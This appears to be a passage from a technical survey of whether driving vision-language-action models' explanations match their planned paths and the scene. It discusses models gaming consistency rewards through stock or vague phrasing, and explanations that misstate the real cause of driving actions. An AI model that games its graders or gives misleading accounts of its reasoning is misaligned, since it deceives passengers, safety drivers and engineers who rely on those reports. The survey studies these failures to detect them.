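| Explanation and consistency | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Explanation, consistency and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

The paper's headline gains are 45 per cent in explanation quality, from 3.1 to 4.5, and 37 per cent in consistency, from 0.62 to 0.85. Both are measured against the same model before reinforcement learning.

In the second row, NVIDIA rewarded only the explanations. The explanations improved greatly, but consistency fell and the paths became slightly less accurate. This suggests that the paths did not closely follow the text, because if they had, better text should have produced better paths.

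Adding the consistency reward improved the paths too. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the explanation at a stop sign described slowing, stopping and then accelerating. Before reinforcement learning, the planned path stopped halfway and never resumed. Afterwards it included all three steps.

These gains probably overstate the improvement, because NVIDIA appears to have measured quality and consistency with the same grader and matching rule that supplied the rewards. A model can raise its consistency score by using standard phrases that the program recognises. NVIDIA also says it has the backbone produce paths as tokens partly for reinforcement learning, but the car follows a path from the action expert. Better agreement between the text and the tokens may therefore not carry over fully to the car's path.

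### How a wrong reason earns full marks for consistency

Suppose a bus has stopped in the lane ahead, and the traffic light beyond it is green. The model writes "slow down and keep to the lane because the light is red" and plans a path that slows down and stays in the lane. The program finds the same two actions in the text and the path, so the reward is 1. The program ignores the camera images and everything after the word "because".

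The grader may notice the mistake, because the reference explanation should mention the bus. But an explanation with the right behaviour and a slightly wrong reason can still get a 3. And if the annotator wrongly believed the human driver was slowing for the light, an explanation that repeats that error gets a 5.

A true statement can also get top scores without influencing the path. "Slow down for the bus" scores 5 for quality and 1 for consistency even if the model brakes only because the car's speed was already falling. Reinforcement learning could make the text and path agree either by making the path depend on the text or by making the text a better prediction of a path the model would have planned anyway. Only an intervention, such as the text edits described in the previous section, can distinguish the two.

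### Better paths with unchanged explanations

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, by Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, examines how reinforcement learning changed a driving model's explanations. The researchers compared Alpamayo 1.5 before and after this stage on 200 samples from NVIDIA's collection of unusual driving events. An annotator judged from the image whether the two versions' explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. They then checked which version's path was closer to the human driver's, measuring forward and sideways error separately.

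After reinforcement learning, sideways accuracy improved most reliably where the explanation had also improved. But the paths often improved where the explanation had stayed the same, and even where the annotator preferred the old one. Forward error fell by a similar amount whether or not the explanations matched the scene, as long as the old and new explanations were of similar quality. The older version did better only where the explanation had changed and both versions were wrong about the scene.

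Foutter and colleagues call the link between explanation quality and path quality inconclusive. The 200 samples fall into six categories, some small, and the judgements are subjective. Even a strong link would not show that better explanations caused better paths, because better perception could improve both. The result does show that developers can't take a falling ADE as evidence that a model's explanations are improving.

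### Five links from the image to the path

Foutter and colleagues argue that comparing the stated decision with the path leaves most of the explanation unchecked. Their own planner writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision about speed and steering, and then outputs 24 waypoints covering six seconds. In their ideal of a faithful model, each step depends only on the one before it:

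image → description → justification → decision → path

With *o* for the image, *z₁*, *z₂* and *z₃* for the three pieces of text and *a* for the path, the probability of a whole output is then

*p*(*z₁* | *o*) · *p*(*z₂* | *z₁*) · *p*(*z₃* | *z₂*) · *p*(*a* | *z₃*).

In such a model, replacing the decision "keep to the lane" with "turn right" would make the path turn right, because the path is computed only from the decision.

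The team checks five links, including one that skips a step.

| Link | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Image to description | The description includes a pedestrian who is not there |
| Description to justification | The road in the description is empty, but the justification is a cyclist ahead |
| Justification to decision | The justification calls for waiting, but the decision is to overtake |
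| Decision to path | The decision is to stop, but the path holds its speed |
| Justification to path | The justification calls for slowing to let a bus pull out, but the path speeds up |

Each of the five links scores 1 if it holds and 0 if it fails. The overall score is their product, so one failure makes it 0. In the stopped-bus example, the false claim about a red light earns NVIDIA's consistency reward, but it would make the first link fail if it appeared in the description.

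Passing all five is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness in this sense. If the model really derives each step from the one before it, and the words carry their ordinary meaning, a perfect judge will find no contradiction. But suppose the model correctly describes a red light, gives it as the reason for stopping, decides to stop and plans a path that stops. It passes all five, yet it may have computed the path directly from the image or from the car's past motion, in which case it would have stopped whatever it had written. The researchers list this first among their method's limitations.

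Their ideal is also too strict for a safe car to meet. A planner given only the decision "stop" would lack the distance to the stop line. A usable planner also needs the images, so the practical question is how much the text contributes to the path.

### Pinocchio, a critic for the five links

Foutter and colleagues trained a critic called Pinocchio to check the links automatically. They collected 40,000 records in four equal groups: explanations that Google's Gemini model had written for recorded drives, outputs from their own planner, records with one part swapped in from another scene, and records in which Gemini had inserted a contradiction. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged the links in every record, using the camera image, an overhead drawing of the path and a chart of the car's speed.

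Four people judged 100 of the records for comparison. Excluding ties, Gemini agreed with the majority in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the link. The people disagreed with each other most about whether the description matched the image.

Pinocchio is a VLM with 4 billion parameters, trained to predict Gemini's verdicts. On 250 new records, its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent cases, was 87 per cent overall. It was lowest for the second link, at 78 per cent, and highest for the third, at 94 per cent.

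Gemini's instructions weaken these labels in two ways. They tell Gemini to compare the justification with the camera image rather than the description, so the labels don't test the second link as the researchers define it. They also let a justification pass if it makes no specific claim about the car's motion. "Proceed with appropriate care" fits almost any path, so a planner could improve its score by writing vaguer text instead of making its driving match its text.

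In reinforcement learning, the planner's reward is the sum of the logarithms of Pinocchio's five probabilities, minus the ADE, plus a term for correct formatting. If Pinocchio gives every link a probability of 0.9, the logarithms add up to 5 × ln 0.9 = −0.53. If one probability drops to 0.01, they add up to −5.03. A single broken link can therefore lower the reward as much as an extra 4.5 metres of ADE.

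The team trained several versions of the planner, differing only in their rewards, on about 100,000 American recordings. The model judge in the table is a general-purpose VLM scoring on NVIDIA's 0-to-5 scale. The text-swap reward is higher when the planner becomes less confident in its path after the researchers replace its reasoning with reasoning for a different manoeuvre. The test used about 20,000 scenarios from Germany, and Gemini judged consistency.

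| Reward | ADE | All five links hold | Image to description | Justification to decision | Decision to path | Justification to path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.117 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 95.1% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| Path only | 4.169 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 95.5% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Text swap | 4.196 m | 43.9% | 55.6% | 95.6% | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Model judge | 4.282 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 97.4% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
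| Pinocchio | 4.324 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 97.3% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

Training with Pinocchio gave the highest overall consistency, 18 percentage points above training with the path-only reward, but average displacement error (ADE) was 3.7 per cent higher. Consistency was also higher than with the model judge, by 3.9 points on German recordings but only 2.4 on American ones. Training with the model judge produced descriptions that matched the images better.

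The planner's justification and decision nearly always agreed, even before reinforcement learning. Most failures occurred where the text had to match the image or the path. Even after training with Pinocchio, nearly three in ten paths did not match the justification. Rewarding accurate paths also raised overall consistency by almost 16 points without any reward for the text, probably because a badly planned path is unlikely to match a sensible explanation.

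The text-swap reward comes closest to rewarding faithfulness, because it depends on what happens when the text changes. It raised overall consistency only half a point more than the path-only reward did, but consistency doesn't measure how much the text influences the path. A better test would be to edit the explanations of all these planners after training and measure how far their paths move. Without that test, the results don't show whether Pinocchio increased the text's influence.

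The larger problem is that Gemini wrote the training explanations, labelled Pinocchio's examples and scored the final outputs. The planner trained with Pinocchio was therefore optimised against a critic that had learned from the final scorer's labels, while the planner trained with the model judge was optimised against a different model. This could account for the first planner's 3.9-point lead. The comparison with human judges does not remove the concern, because it used records from before this training, and reinforcement learning favours any output that the critic wrongly accepts. Human ratings of the final explanations would be better evidence. The tests are also open-loop, so they don't show whether more consistent explanations lead to safer driving.

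### Hazards inserted into real scenes

Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to matter most in rare, dangerous situations. They had Gemini add one hazard to the front-camera image in each of 66 German scenes, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle driving the wrong way or a fallen cyclist. They ran each planner on the original and edited scenes. Gemini then compared the results without being told which hazard to look for. It gave separate scores from 0 to 2 for the text, the path, and their consistency with each other and the hazard. The table gives the share of scenes that scored 2.

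| Planner | Text responds correctly | Path responds correctly | Text and path both respond and agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained with path-only reward | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Trained with model judge | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo 1.5 that the paper reports in the last column is five scenes against three, which could easily be chance. The difference in the paths is larger, at 21 scenes against 10, although the two planners also differ in design and training data.

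The same figures cast doubt on how much the text influenced the path. The planner trained with Pinocchio planned a correct response in 21 scenes, but its text received full marks in only 12. So in at least nine scenes, the path responded correctly although the text did not clearly identify the hazard and state a suitable response. If Gemini scored those scenes correctly, something other than the text influenced the path, even in a planner trained for faithfulness.

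Other planners instead described an appropriate response but did not plan it. In a scene with an added cyclist, the planner trained on paths alone wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield, then planned to steer without slowing.

None of the planners had trained on AI-generated images, so some failures may be reactions to an unfamiliar kind of image. Alpamayo 1.5 normally receives images from several cameras at several moments, so a hazard added to the front-camera image could contradict the rest of its input. The researchers treat the results as a rough indication of how well the reasoning copes with unfamiliar scenes, not as a measure of driving ability.

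### Training planners to carry out a stated decision

Agreement is easier to check when the model has to state its decision in a fixed form, though a bare decision such as "slow down" explains little. *WorkDrive* (2026), a method for driving through roadworks, has the model state a sideways action and rewards it when the path's average curvature matches. Output in the wrong format gets no reward. In *DriveMA* (2026), the model states simple actions that rules can compare with its path, and the training labels for these actions come from the human driver's path. A version with 4 billion parameters scored 8.079 on Waymo's benchmark of rare driving situations, the best result reported at that time.

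In *Commit2Drive*, Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026) built a planner that has to use the stated decision. They started from MindDrive, a driving VLA by the developers of ORION, and measured how often its stated speed decision matched the path it planned. They labelled a path "stop" if the car would be moving at less than 0.5 metres per second after three seconds, "slow" or "accelerate" if its speed would change by more than 1 metre per second over that time, and "keep" otherwise.

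By this rule, MindDrive's decision contradicted its path in 83.5 per cent of frames. The rate was lower, at 19.8 per cent, for decisions to stop or slow down, where disagreement matters most for safety. But on one simulated route, MindDrive's decision in five frames was to maintain a slow or moderate speed while its path accelerated, and the car hit a pedestrian.

Commit2Drive's language model outputs a decision and a number, such as slowing to 4 metres per second. A lookup table and a small network turn these into a code for the planner. The code contains nothing else from the language model, but the planner also receives information about the scene and could learn to ignore the code. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues created several versions of each training example. They kept the recorded route but changed the speed to match other decisions, and excluded versions that broke certain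 traffic rules or caused a collision. The planner then needs the language model's decision to predict the right path, just as SimLingo's model needs the instructions in Action Dreaming.

In closed-loop tests on ten routes, Commit2Drive's stated decision contradicted its planned path in 1.8 per cent of frames. In an earlier version, removing the additional training paths raised the mismatch from 2 to 25 per cent. When the researchers forced a different decision, Commit2Drive's path followed it in at least 99 per cent of frames, compared with 27 to 30 per cent for MindDrive. This intervention shows that the stated decision determines the planned speed, which a consistency score cannot establish.

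The researchers ran a similar test on SimLingo. Its path followed explicit instructions in nearly all frames, but when they changed the decision in the model's own commentary, the path followed the new decision far less often. A planner can therefore follow a passenger's instructions and still make little use of its own explanation.

The method covers only decisions about speed, and it doesn't check the reasons given for them. If the language model outputs a decision to slow because of a red light that doesn't exist, the planner will still slow the car. Commit2Drive's driving score of 78.50 was better than the 73.24 MindDrive got on the same computer, but close to MindDrive's published 78.04. Following the text therefore didn't make the planner drive worse, but there is little evidence that it made the planner drive much better.

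With Commit2Drive, the car's actual motion contradicted the stated decision in 52.4 per cent of frames, because the model makes a new decision at every step and can replace "slow" with "keep" a moment later. For SimLingo, the figure was 21 per cent, although its statements contradicted its own planned paths in 49.3 per cent of frames. A passenger who compared each model's text with what the car did next would find SimLingo more accurate, even though Commit2Drive's text has more influence on each plan.

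### Checking agreement while the car drives

Software could also compare each explanation with the planned path before the car follows it. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, tested this idea on 150 outputs collected from Alpamayo 1.5 in NVIDIA's simulator. They first set aside 50 explanations that misdescribed the scene, proposed something unsafe or made no sense. In 26 of the remaining 100 cases, the path did not match the explanation. Only 74 of the 150 outputs therefore had both a sound explanation and a matching path, although Alpamayo 1.5 had already been trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the outputs for variety, so these are not rates for ordinary driving. One person labelled most of the outputs.

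Yu and colleagues reconstructed Alpamayo-R1's matching rule from NVIDIA's description. Their version detected 9 of the 26 mismatches and raised 13 false alarms, so it judged 70 of the 100 cases correctly. A program that always answered "consistent" would have been right in 74. NVIDIA's own program may work better. If it doesn't, the consistency reward often went to the wrong outputs, and the rise from 0.62 to 0.85 is weak evidence of better agreement.

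Bends in the road are a common source of error in judging whether words and driving agree. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a rubbish bin, and its path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading. But the road curved right, and within its lane the car moved from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. The path therefore matched the text, but the endpoint test by Manalu and colleagues would have counted this as a contradiction.

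The researchers therefore gave language models both the waypoints and the car's position relative to its lane, and had them judge whether the text and path agreed. The best judge, Claude Opus 5.5, detected 21 of the 26 mismatches with 4 false alarms. Without the lane information, it detected 18 with 15 false alarms.

Mismatches were a useful warning of danger. Seven of the 26 paths that didn't match their explanations were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that did. But in a separate set of 15 unsafe paths, five matched their explanations. This can happen when, for example, a car announces a lane change and then cuts in too closely.

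Speed is another obstacle. One of the language models took a median of 3.75 seconds to judge each path, while the car makes a new plan every 0.1 seconds. Jev 1.14, which outputs probabilities instead of text, took only about 0.1 seconds but raised false alarms on 22 of the 74 matching paths. Requiring two alarms in a row reduces false alarms but misses more real mismatches.

An alarm also doesn't show whether the text or the path is wrong. When MindDrive's statements and paths conflicted in recorded drives, Zhang and colleagues found that the statement was wrong in 71 per cent of cases and the path in 13 per cent. Changing the path to fit the text would usually have made the driving worse. But in the scene with the added cyclist, the text correctly described slowing down and the path was wrong. A cautious response, such as slowing down after any alarm, might avoid having to choose between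 the two, but Yu and colleagues did not use their monitor's alarms to change the driving. They also removed the unreliable explanations by hand before testing the monitor, which would receive those explanations too in a moving car.

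## Tests of whether the model describes the scene correctly

An explanation can match the car's path, and even help produce it, and still be false. Suppose a car is approaching a green traffic light, a bus has stopped in the car's lane and a cyclist is riding on the right. The model might leave out the bus (a missed object), mention a pedestrian who isn't there (an invented object) or call the light red (a wrong property). It might also say that the car is slowing for the cyclist, who isn't in the way (a wrong cause). A wrong cause is the hardest of these errors to detect because every object mentioned is really in the scene.

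### Why shared words are a poor test

Researchers have often scored driving text by its overlap with a reference answer. ROUGE-L, a measure from research on automatic summaries, finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, ignoring any words in between. If the texts have *m* and *n* words and share *L* of them in this way, the usual score is

2*L* / (*m* + *n*).

If the reference is "There is a pedestrian on the right and the light ahead is red", a model that writes the same sentence with "green" instead of "red" matches 12 of 13 words and scores 0.92. "Red light, with someone walking on the right" scores 0.29, because the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference, in order, is "on the right". The lower-scoring sentence is true, and a car that acted on the higher-scoring one could drive into the junction on red.

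A model can also score well on word overlap by knowing the usual form of the answers. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, found that DriveLM, a VLM trained on driving questions, easily beat the other models on ROUGE-L. When a language model graded the same answers for content, DriveLM fell behind GPT-4o and the largest Qwen2-VL, because its training had mostly taught it the form of the answers.

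### Model judges and yes-or-no questions

Using a language model as the judge solves the problem of the green light but creates others. Xie and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, which scored answers from text alone, without access to the images. In one of their examples, it gave an answer 86 points out of 100 when it had only the scoring guide and the correct answer, 65 when it also had the question, and 60 when it had a description of the object as well. In another example, with water on the camera lens, Qwen2-VL listed vehicles, traffic lights and pedestrians as the important objects, which would fit almost any street. That answer got 60 points, including 25 for clarity and grammar.

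Language models judge explanations more reliably when they have the facts and a narrow question. For *VLADriveBench*, researchers at Uber gave three language models the true type and position of the one important object in a simulated scene. The models then decided by majority whether an explanation mentioned the object, what colour it gave for a traffic light and whether it contained invented details. A person who labelled 200 explanations agreed with the judges almost perfectly. On real roads, somebody would first have to establish the important object's type and position.

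Agreement between language models used as judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because two models can make the same mistake. In *CausalDriveBench*, the scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.97.

Yes-or-no questions can be scored without a judge, but they are easy to guess. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) tested six small open models on 26,788 of them, taking the correct answers from existing image annotations. Judging by the published scores, about three quarters of the correct answers to questions about the positions and likely behaviour of other road users were "no", so a program that always answered "no" would have scored about 75 per cent, higher than five of the six models did. Moondream, the weakest model, was biased towards "yes". It was right in 92 per cent of cases where the correct answer was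 "yes" but 14 per cent where it was "no".

Most of the models also had trouble with negation. On questions about driving in bad weather, the models usually kept their answers when the researchers reworded a question without changing its meaning. But when a "not" reversed the meaning, five of the six were right only 37 to 52 per cent of the time, which is about chance or worse. The sixth, Qwen2.5-VL, was right 73 per cent of the time.

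### DriveBench and answers without images

Xie and colleagues built DriveBench to test whether VLMs base their answers about driving on what the cameras show. They used 200 moments from nuScenes and 1,261 questions about what nearby objects were doing, what would happen next and what the car should do. Twelve models answered with the original images, with 15 kinds of damaged images (including dark, foggy and blurred ones and frames lost from a failed camera), and with only black images.

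| Model | Planning score, original images | Planning score, damaged images | Planning score, black images | Object questions correct, original images | Object questions correct, black images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.75 | 75.36 | 73.21 | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 61.30 | 63.07 | 53.35 | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 31.91 | 28.36 | 46.30 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 45.27 | 44.36 | 27.58 | 55.0% | 34.5% |

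The object questions had three options, so guessing would score about 33 per cent. People scored 93.3 per cent with the original images. GPT-4o did as well in the dark as in the light, apparently because each question named the camera and the object's position in the image, which is often enough to guess how a vehicle is moving. But Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-NeXT lost much of their accuracy when the images were removed, so they had been using them.

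When the researchers mentioned the damage in the question, many models began to reply that they could not tell. GPT-4o's accuracy fell for 14 of the 15 kinds of damage, by up to 14 points. A benchmark that counts only right answers penalises such replies, although a driver would want them from a system that cannot see the scene.

These models are old, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Drive-KD* (Lian, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on DriveBench, and GPT-5.1 averaged 46.17. This score can't be compared with GPT-4o's results because *Drive-KD* used a different judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, and merged two of the tasks. In the same comparison, a 2-billion-parameter model that Lian and colleagues had trained on driving questions scored 46.25. Either this small model understands road scenes about as well as GPT-5.1, or the benchmark still rewards familiarity with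 its style of answer. The earlier result for DriveLM makes the second explanation more likely.

Later tests suggest that a model's responses depend heavily on whether it is allowed to decline to answer. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) let models abstain. With the images removed, Gemma-4-12B abstained on 2,884 of 2,991 questions. Gangisetty and colleagues required a "yes" or "no" in their main test. They also asked some models for a short justification, and without images the models often gave confident driving advice.

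General-purpose models have the same weakness outside driving. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five models answered correctly without the image on 2,190 of 4,751 questions. This figure overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses by any of the five. On a question with four options, five models guessing at random would produce at least one right answer 76 per cent of the time.

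A driving VLA can also rely on car-state inputs. Song and colleagues trained models without images, and those inputs were enough for the models to plan well.

### False statements by driving VLAs

*VLADriveBench* measured the errors of three driving VLAs in CARLA. Each scene had clear weather, no other traffic and one thing that mattered, such as a pedestrian, a stopped car or a traffic light.

| Measure | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
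|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a pedestrian in its lane, 10 to 20 m ahead | 25.4% | 75.2% | 75.8% |
| Mentions a red light less than 10 m ahead | 85.5% | 74.8% | 88.5% |
| Gives the right colour when it mentions that light | 54.0% | 72.1% | 87.3% |
| Invents something when a pedestrian is in its lane, over 20 m ahead | 71.8% | 20.8% | 19.4% |

Multiplying the second and third rows gives a rough rate for correctly reporting a nearby red light: 46 per cent for ORION, 54 for Alpamayo-R1 and 77 for Alpamayo 1.5. All three models nearly always mentioned a stopped car that blocked the lane.

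The cars in these tests drove at up to 8.5 metres per second. Gentle braking from that speed, at 2 metres per second squared, takes about 18 metres, so the car has to react to a pedestrian in the zone where ORION mentioned one only a quarter of the time.

An omission doesn't prove that the network failed to detect something, though. An Alpamayo explanation is a single sentence, and both Alpamayo models' explanations mentioned a stopped car in the next lane less often as the vehicle approached it and it ceased to matter. Leaving out irrelevant objects is sensible, but a reader then can't tell whether the network failed to detect an object or omitted it as irrelevant.

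ORION's hallucinations were mostly vehicles that did not exist, even after the researchers excluded a phantom car 30 metres ahead that it often reported. The Alpamayo models more often made up what a real car was doing, for example describing a stopped car as overtaking. They were trained on real video rather than CARLA's simulated images, so they may make fewer such errors on the road. ORION was trained on CARLA, so its errors can't be explained by unfamiliar images.

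Tests with edited photographs of real roads have produced mixed results. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* found that Alpamayo 1.5 rarely described both an inserted hazard and a suitable response correctly. But when Manalu and colleagues erased an object, none of the new explanations treated it as still present. Unedited recordings are of limited use for measuring missed hazards because, as Cercola and colleagues point out, they contain almost no scenes in which a moving car has to brake for a stationary obstacle in its path.

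A model's false statements can affect its driving. On an empty suburban road in CARLA, Alpamayo 1.5 described speed bumps and animals that were not there, and did not finish the route in any of its four runs. When the Uber team replaced its text with a sentence saying that the road was clear and the car should accelerate, it finished every time.

When the same sentence was false, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. With the model's own text, the car had always stopped. The false sentence had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane, apparently because the obstacle was conspicuous enough to override the text. The team warns that unfamiliar images probably made the model rely more on its text, so the effect should be weaker on real roads.

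Errors in ORION's descriptions matter less to its driving, because the meaning of the text hardly affected its planned path. One of its own explanations shortened the path by 0.44 metres on average, and the same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres.

There is less evidence on wrong causes. *CausalDriveBench* tested ten driving VLAs on 7,285 questions about cause and effect in driving scenes. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9 per cent correctly, and UniDrive-VLA 54.9 per cent. Judges also scored each model from 0 to 2 on how well it identified the mechanism behind an event, and Alpamayo 1.5 averaged 0.78. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1.5 mainly to explain its own next move, so some of its failures may come from the question format.

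A model that describes a scene correctly may still respond to it wrongly. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) added objects to the car's path in real scenes and tested four driving VLAs and two world-action models. The models largely failed to handle these hazards, although the results suggest they often recognised them. Retraining only the path-planning part of one model, ReCogDrive, taught it to brake, including for kinds of objects it had not trained on.

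### Answers that change from one run to the next

A model may answer a question correctly by luck. In *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs*, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated multiple-choice driving questions with the options in a different order and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right every time. Accuracy fell from 76.2 to 66.1 per cent for GPT-4o, from 79.1 to 69.1 for Qwen2.5-VL, and from 55.1 to 33.8 for LLaVA-1.5, an older model with 7 billion parameters. Of the questions GPT-4o answered correctly in one round, it therefore got about one in eight wrong in some other round.

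Models' written answers seem more consistent than their numerical ratings. *Robusto-2* (2026) ran each model 20 times on the same driving questions. A model's written answers resembled each other far more than they resembled another model's, but its numerical ratings varied from run to run. A model can repeat the same false statement in every run, so consistent answers aren't necessarily correct.

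Driving VLAs write a new explanation several times a second, so contradictions can arise within one manoeuvre. The Uber team saw Alpamayo models switch between conflicting decisions, such as turning left and turning right, in consecutive steps. The team also inspected 126 ORION explanations by hand and found that 14.3 per cent contained an internal contradiction. The rate was below 0.2 per cent for the Alpamayo models, whose explanations are much shorter.

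### Darkness, rain and obstructed cameras

Bad visibility lowers accuracy on some questions much more than on others. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) added glare, fog, motion blur and patches of lens obstruction to the images given to Alpamayo 1.5 and four VLMs. Alpamayo's accuracy on questions from French driving theory tests stayed close to 45.5 per cent, probably because many of these questions depend on knowing the rules. On questions about objects in nuScenes scenes, its accuracy fell from 50.0 per cent to between 43.6 and 47.4 per cent. Glare harmed Qwen3.5-9B the most, lowering its accuracy from 42.1 to 29.5 per cent.

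A model could hand over to a person when it is unsure, but only if its confidence reflects how often it is right. Under glare, Gemma4-E4B answered 30 per cent of the nuScenes questions correctly, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 63 percentage points on average. Mammen and colleagues also tested whether a measure of uncertainty could separate right answers from wrong ones. For Alpamayo 1.5 on clean nuScenes images, the measure rated a right answer as more certain than a wrong one 51.7 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance.

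Some of the lost accuracy may be recoverable. A technique that gives more weight to relevant parts of the image raised Alpamayo's accuracy on clean images by 7 to 8 points in both tests, which suggests the model had been underusing what was visible. On a third test, about distances and directions, the technique lowered accuracy by 4 points.

Artificial fog only approximates real fog. *ObsDriveBench* (2026) used recordings of real fog, rain, snow and low light, and existing VLMs consistently did worse in these conditions. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) tested planned paths instead of answers in 1,040 real night scenes with something in the car's way. It obscured part of the image, either over the hazard or elsewhere. Covering the hazard made AutoVLA drive 2.75 metres further and raised its collision rate by 4.4 percentage points. Qwen-Drive's collision rate rose by 9 points. These increases confirm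 that both planners were using their view of the hazard at night. In 186 rain scenes, the change in collisions was too small to distinguish from chance.

Performance can also collapse suddenly. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) shows a scene, chosen to illustrate the effect, in which one model's planning score fell from 94 to 86 out of 100 as the researchers increased the blur in the image. With slightly more blur, the planned path left the road. Deliberately altered scenes can mislead such models too.

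### Unfamiliar countries

A model may describe a foreign road sign accurately but misinterpret what it requires. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026) tests for this with multiple-choice questions about driving in particular regions. The three strongest models tested scored 11 to 17 percentage points lower when the researchers removed the image, but only 1 to 4 points lower when they blurred it. The models were therefore using the general layout of the scene but little fine detail.

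Adding the relevant local rule to the prompt made a larger difference, raising the accuracy of the four models tested by 13 to 18 points on blurred images. Prompting the models to reason before answering helped none of them and lowered the accuracy of two by about 6 points. For a carmaker entering a new country, supplying the traffic code looks like a better first step than having the model write longer explanations.

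*Robusto-2* compared VLMs with people from Lima and New York. The models' numerical ratings differed from people's by about 0.8 standard deviations, and geography mattered less. The models' judgements thus differed from people's in general, rather than simply reflecting a New Yorker's view of Lima.

### Perception in the newest general-purpose models

Driving VLAs inherit much of their perception from general-purpose VLMs, and perception is still a common cause of failure in those models. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models and attributed 53 per cent to visual perception and only 5 per cent to abstract reasoning. These are shares of failures, not error rates, so perception can account for most of a model's failures even if the model rarely fails. The figures do suggest that longer written reasoning would leave many of these failures uncorrected.

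The same study found that models tend to fail in the same way. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80 per cent of the failures had the same cause. This makes one VLM less useful for checking another's description of the road.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) breaks perception into 21 abilities. GPT-6 Astra, the model that completed the parking-lot course, came first outright in 11 of them but trailed Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving colour. Counting was the weakest ability across the models, with accuracies between 4.6 and 27.5 per cent. The test is not about roads, and its questions may be much harder than telling a red light from a green one, but a high overall score does not guarantee every skill a driver needs.

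## What explanations do for passengers and safety drivers

A false explanation can do harm even when it doesn't affect the car's path, because people act on what they read. Passengers mostly want to know that an unexpected manoeuvre has a good reason. A safety driver has to predict what the car will do next to decide when to take over. Engineers and accident investigators use explanations afterwards to find out what went wrong.

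A false explanation can hide a fault or cause needless alarm. For example, a car might stop on a clear road because its planner has detected a vehicle that isn't there, while the screen says it is waiting for a traffic cone at the kerb. The explanation would reassure the passenger even though the car has a fault. The safety driver would learn to expect stops near cones and be unprepared when the car brakes for another nonexistent vehicle on a fast road. An engineer might spend weeks collecting images of cones without fixing the fault. If the screen instead says "cyclist" when the car is correctly giving way to a pedestrian, a nervous driver may take over from a car that was driving well.

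### Explanations that the planner has to use

A test car belonging to the robotaxi company Motional stopped for a phantom vehicle near a cone, and a display designed by Motional and MIT helped reveal the cause. The system behind the display is called the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) first described it as a preprint, and *Nature* published the work in September 2026.

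CW-Net writes no sentences. It displays short labels from a fixed list, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". Motional's planner is a neural network that condenses the sensor data into an internal summary and then decides on a trajectory. The researchers inserted CW-Net between these two stages. If *x* is the sensor data and *h*(*x*) the summary, CW-Net computes a list of concept values *c*, and the last stage *g* uses them to decide what the car does:

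*c* = *C*(*h*(*x*)), decision = *g*(*c*).

According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the team trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled driving scenes and also trained it to imitate the original planner's decisions. This reduced driving performance only slightly. Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer and co-author of the paper, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the difference in performance from leading planners was less than 1 per cent.

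In Alpamayo, the action expert can bypass the explanation by using the images and past motion directly. CW-Net is meant to prevent this, since its last stage acts only on the concept values. Tomov contrasts these "causally faithful" explanations with natural-language ones, which people can understand but which may be inaccurate.

However, a concept value can influence the decision and still describe the road incorrectly. The preprint reports a precision of 23 per cent, which means that fewer than one in four of the concepts CW-Net reported were present, so the person in the driver's seat sees mostly false labels. Low precision is common for rare events. For example, if a concept applies in one scene in 100, a classifier that detects every instance and raises a false alarm in only 3.4 per cent of the other scenes has a precision of 23 per cent.

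The label may also describe the value poorly. Training encourages the value for "close to cyclist" to rise near cyclists, but small variations in it could also carry other information that the last stage uses. The value would then still be a real cause of the decision, but its label would be partly misleading, as can happen with the internal entries for words in Alpamayo.

The fixed list has a clear advantage over sentences because CW-Net computes a value for every concept at every moment. A low value for "close to cyclist" is therefore informative, while the absence of a cyclist from a one-sentence explanation means little. However, CW-Net cannot express anything outside its list. A driving VLA can write that a van is blocking the view of a crossing, but CW-Net could report this only if somebody had defined and labelled such a concept beforehand.

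### What the safety driver learned

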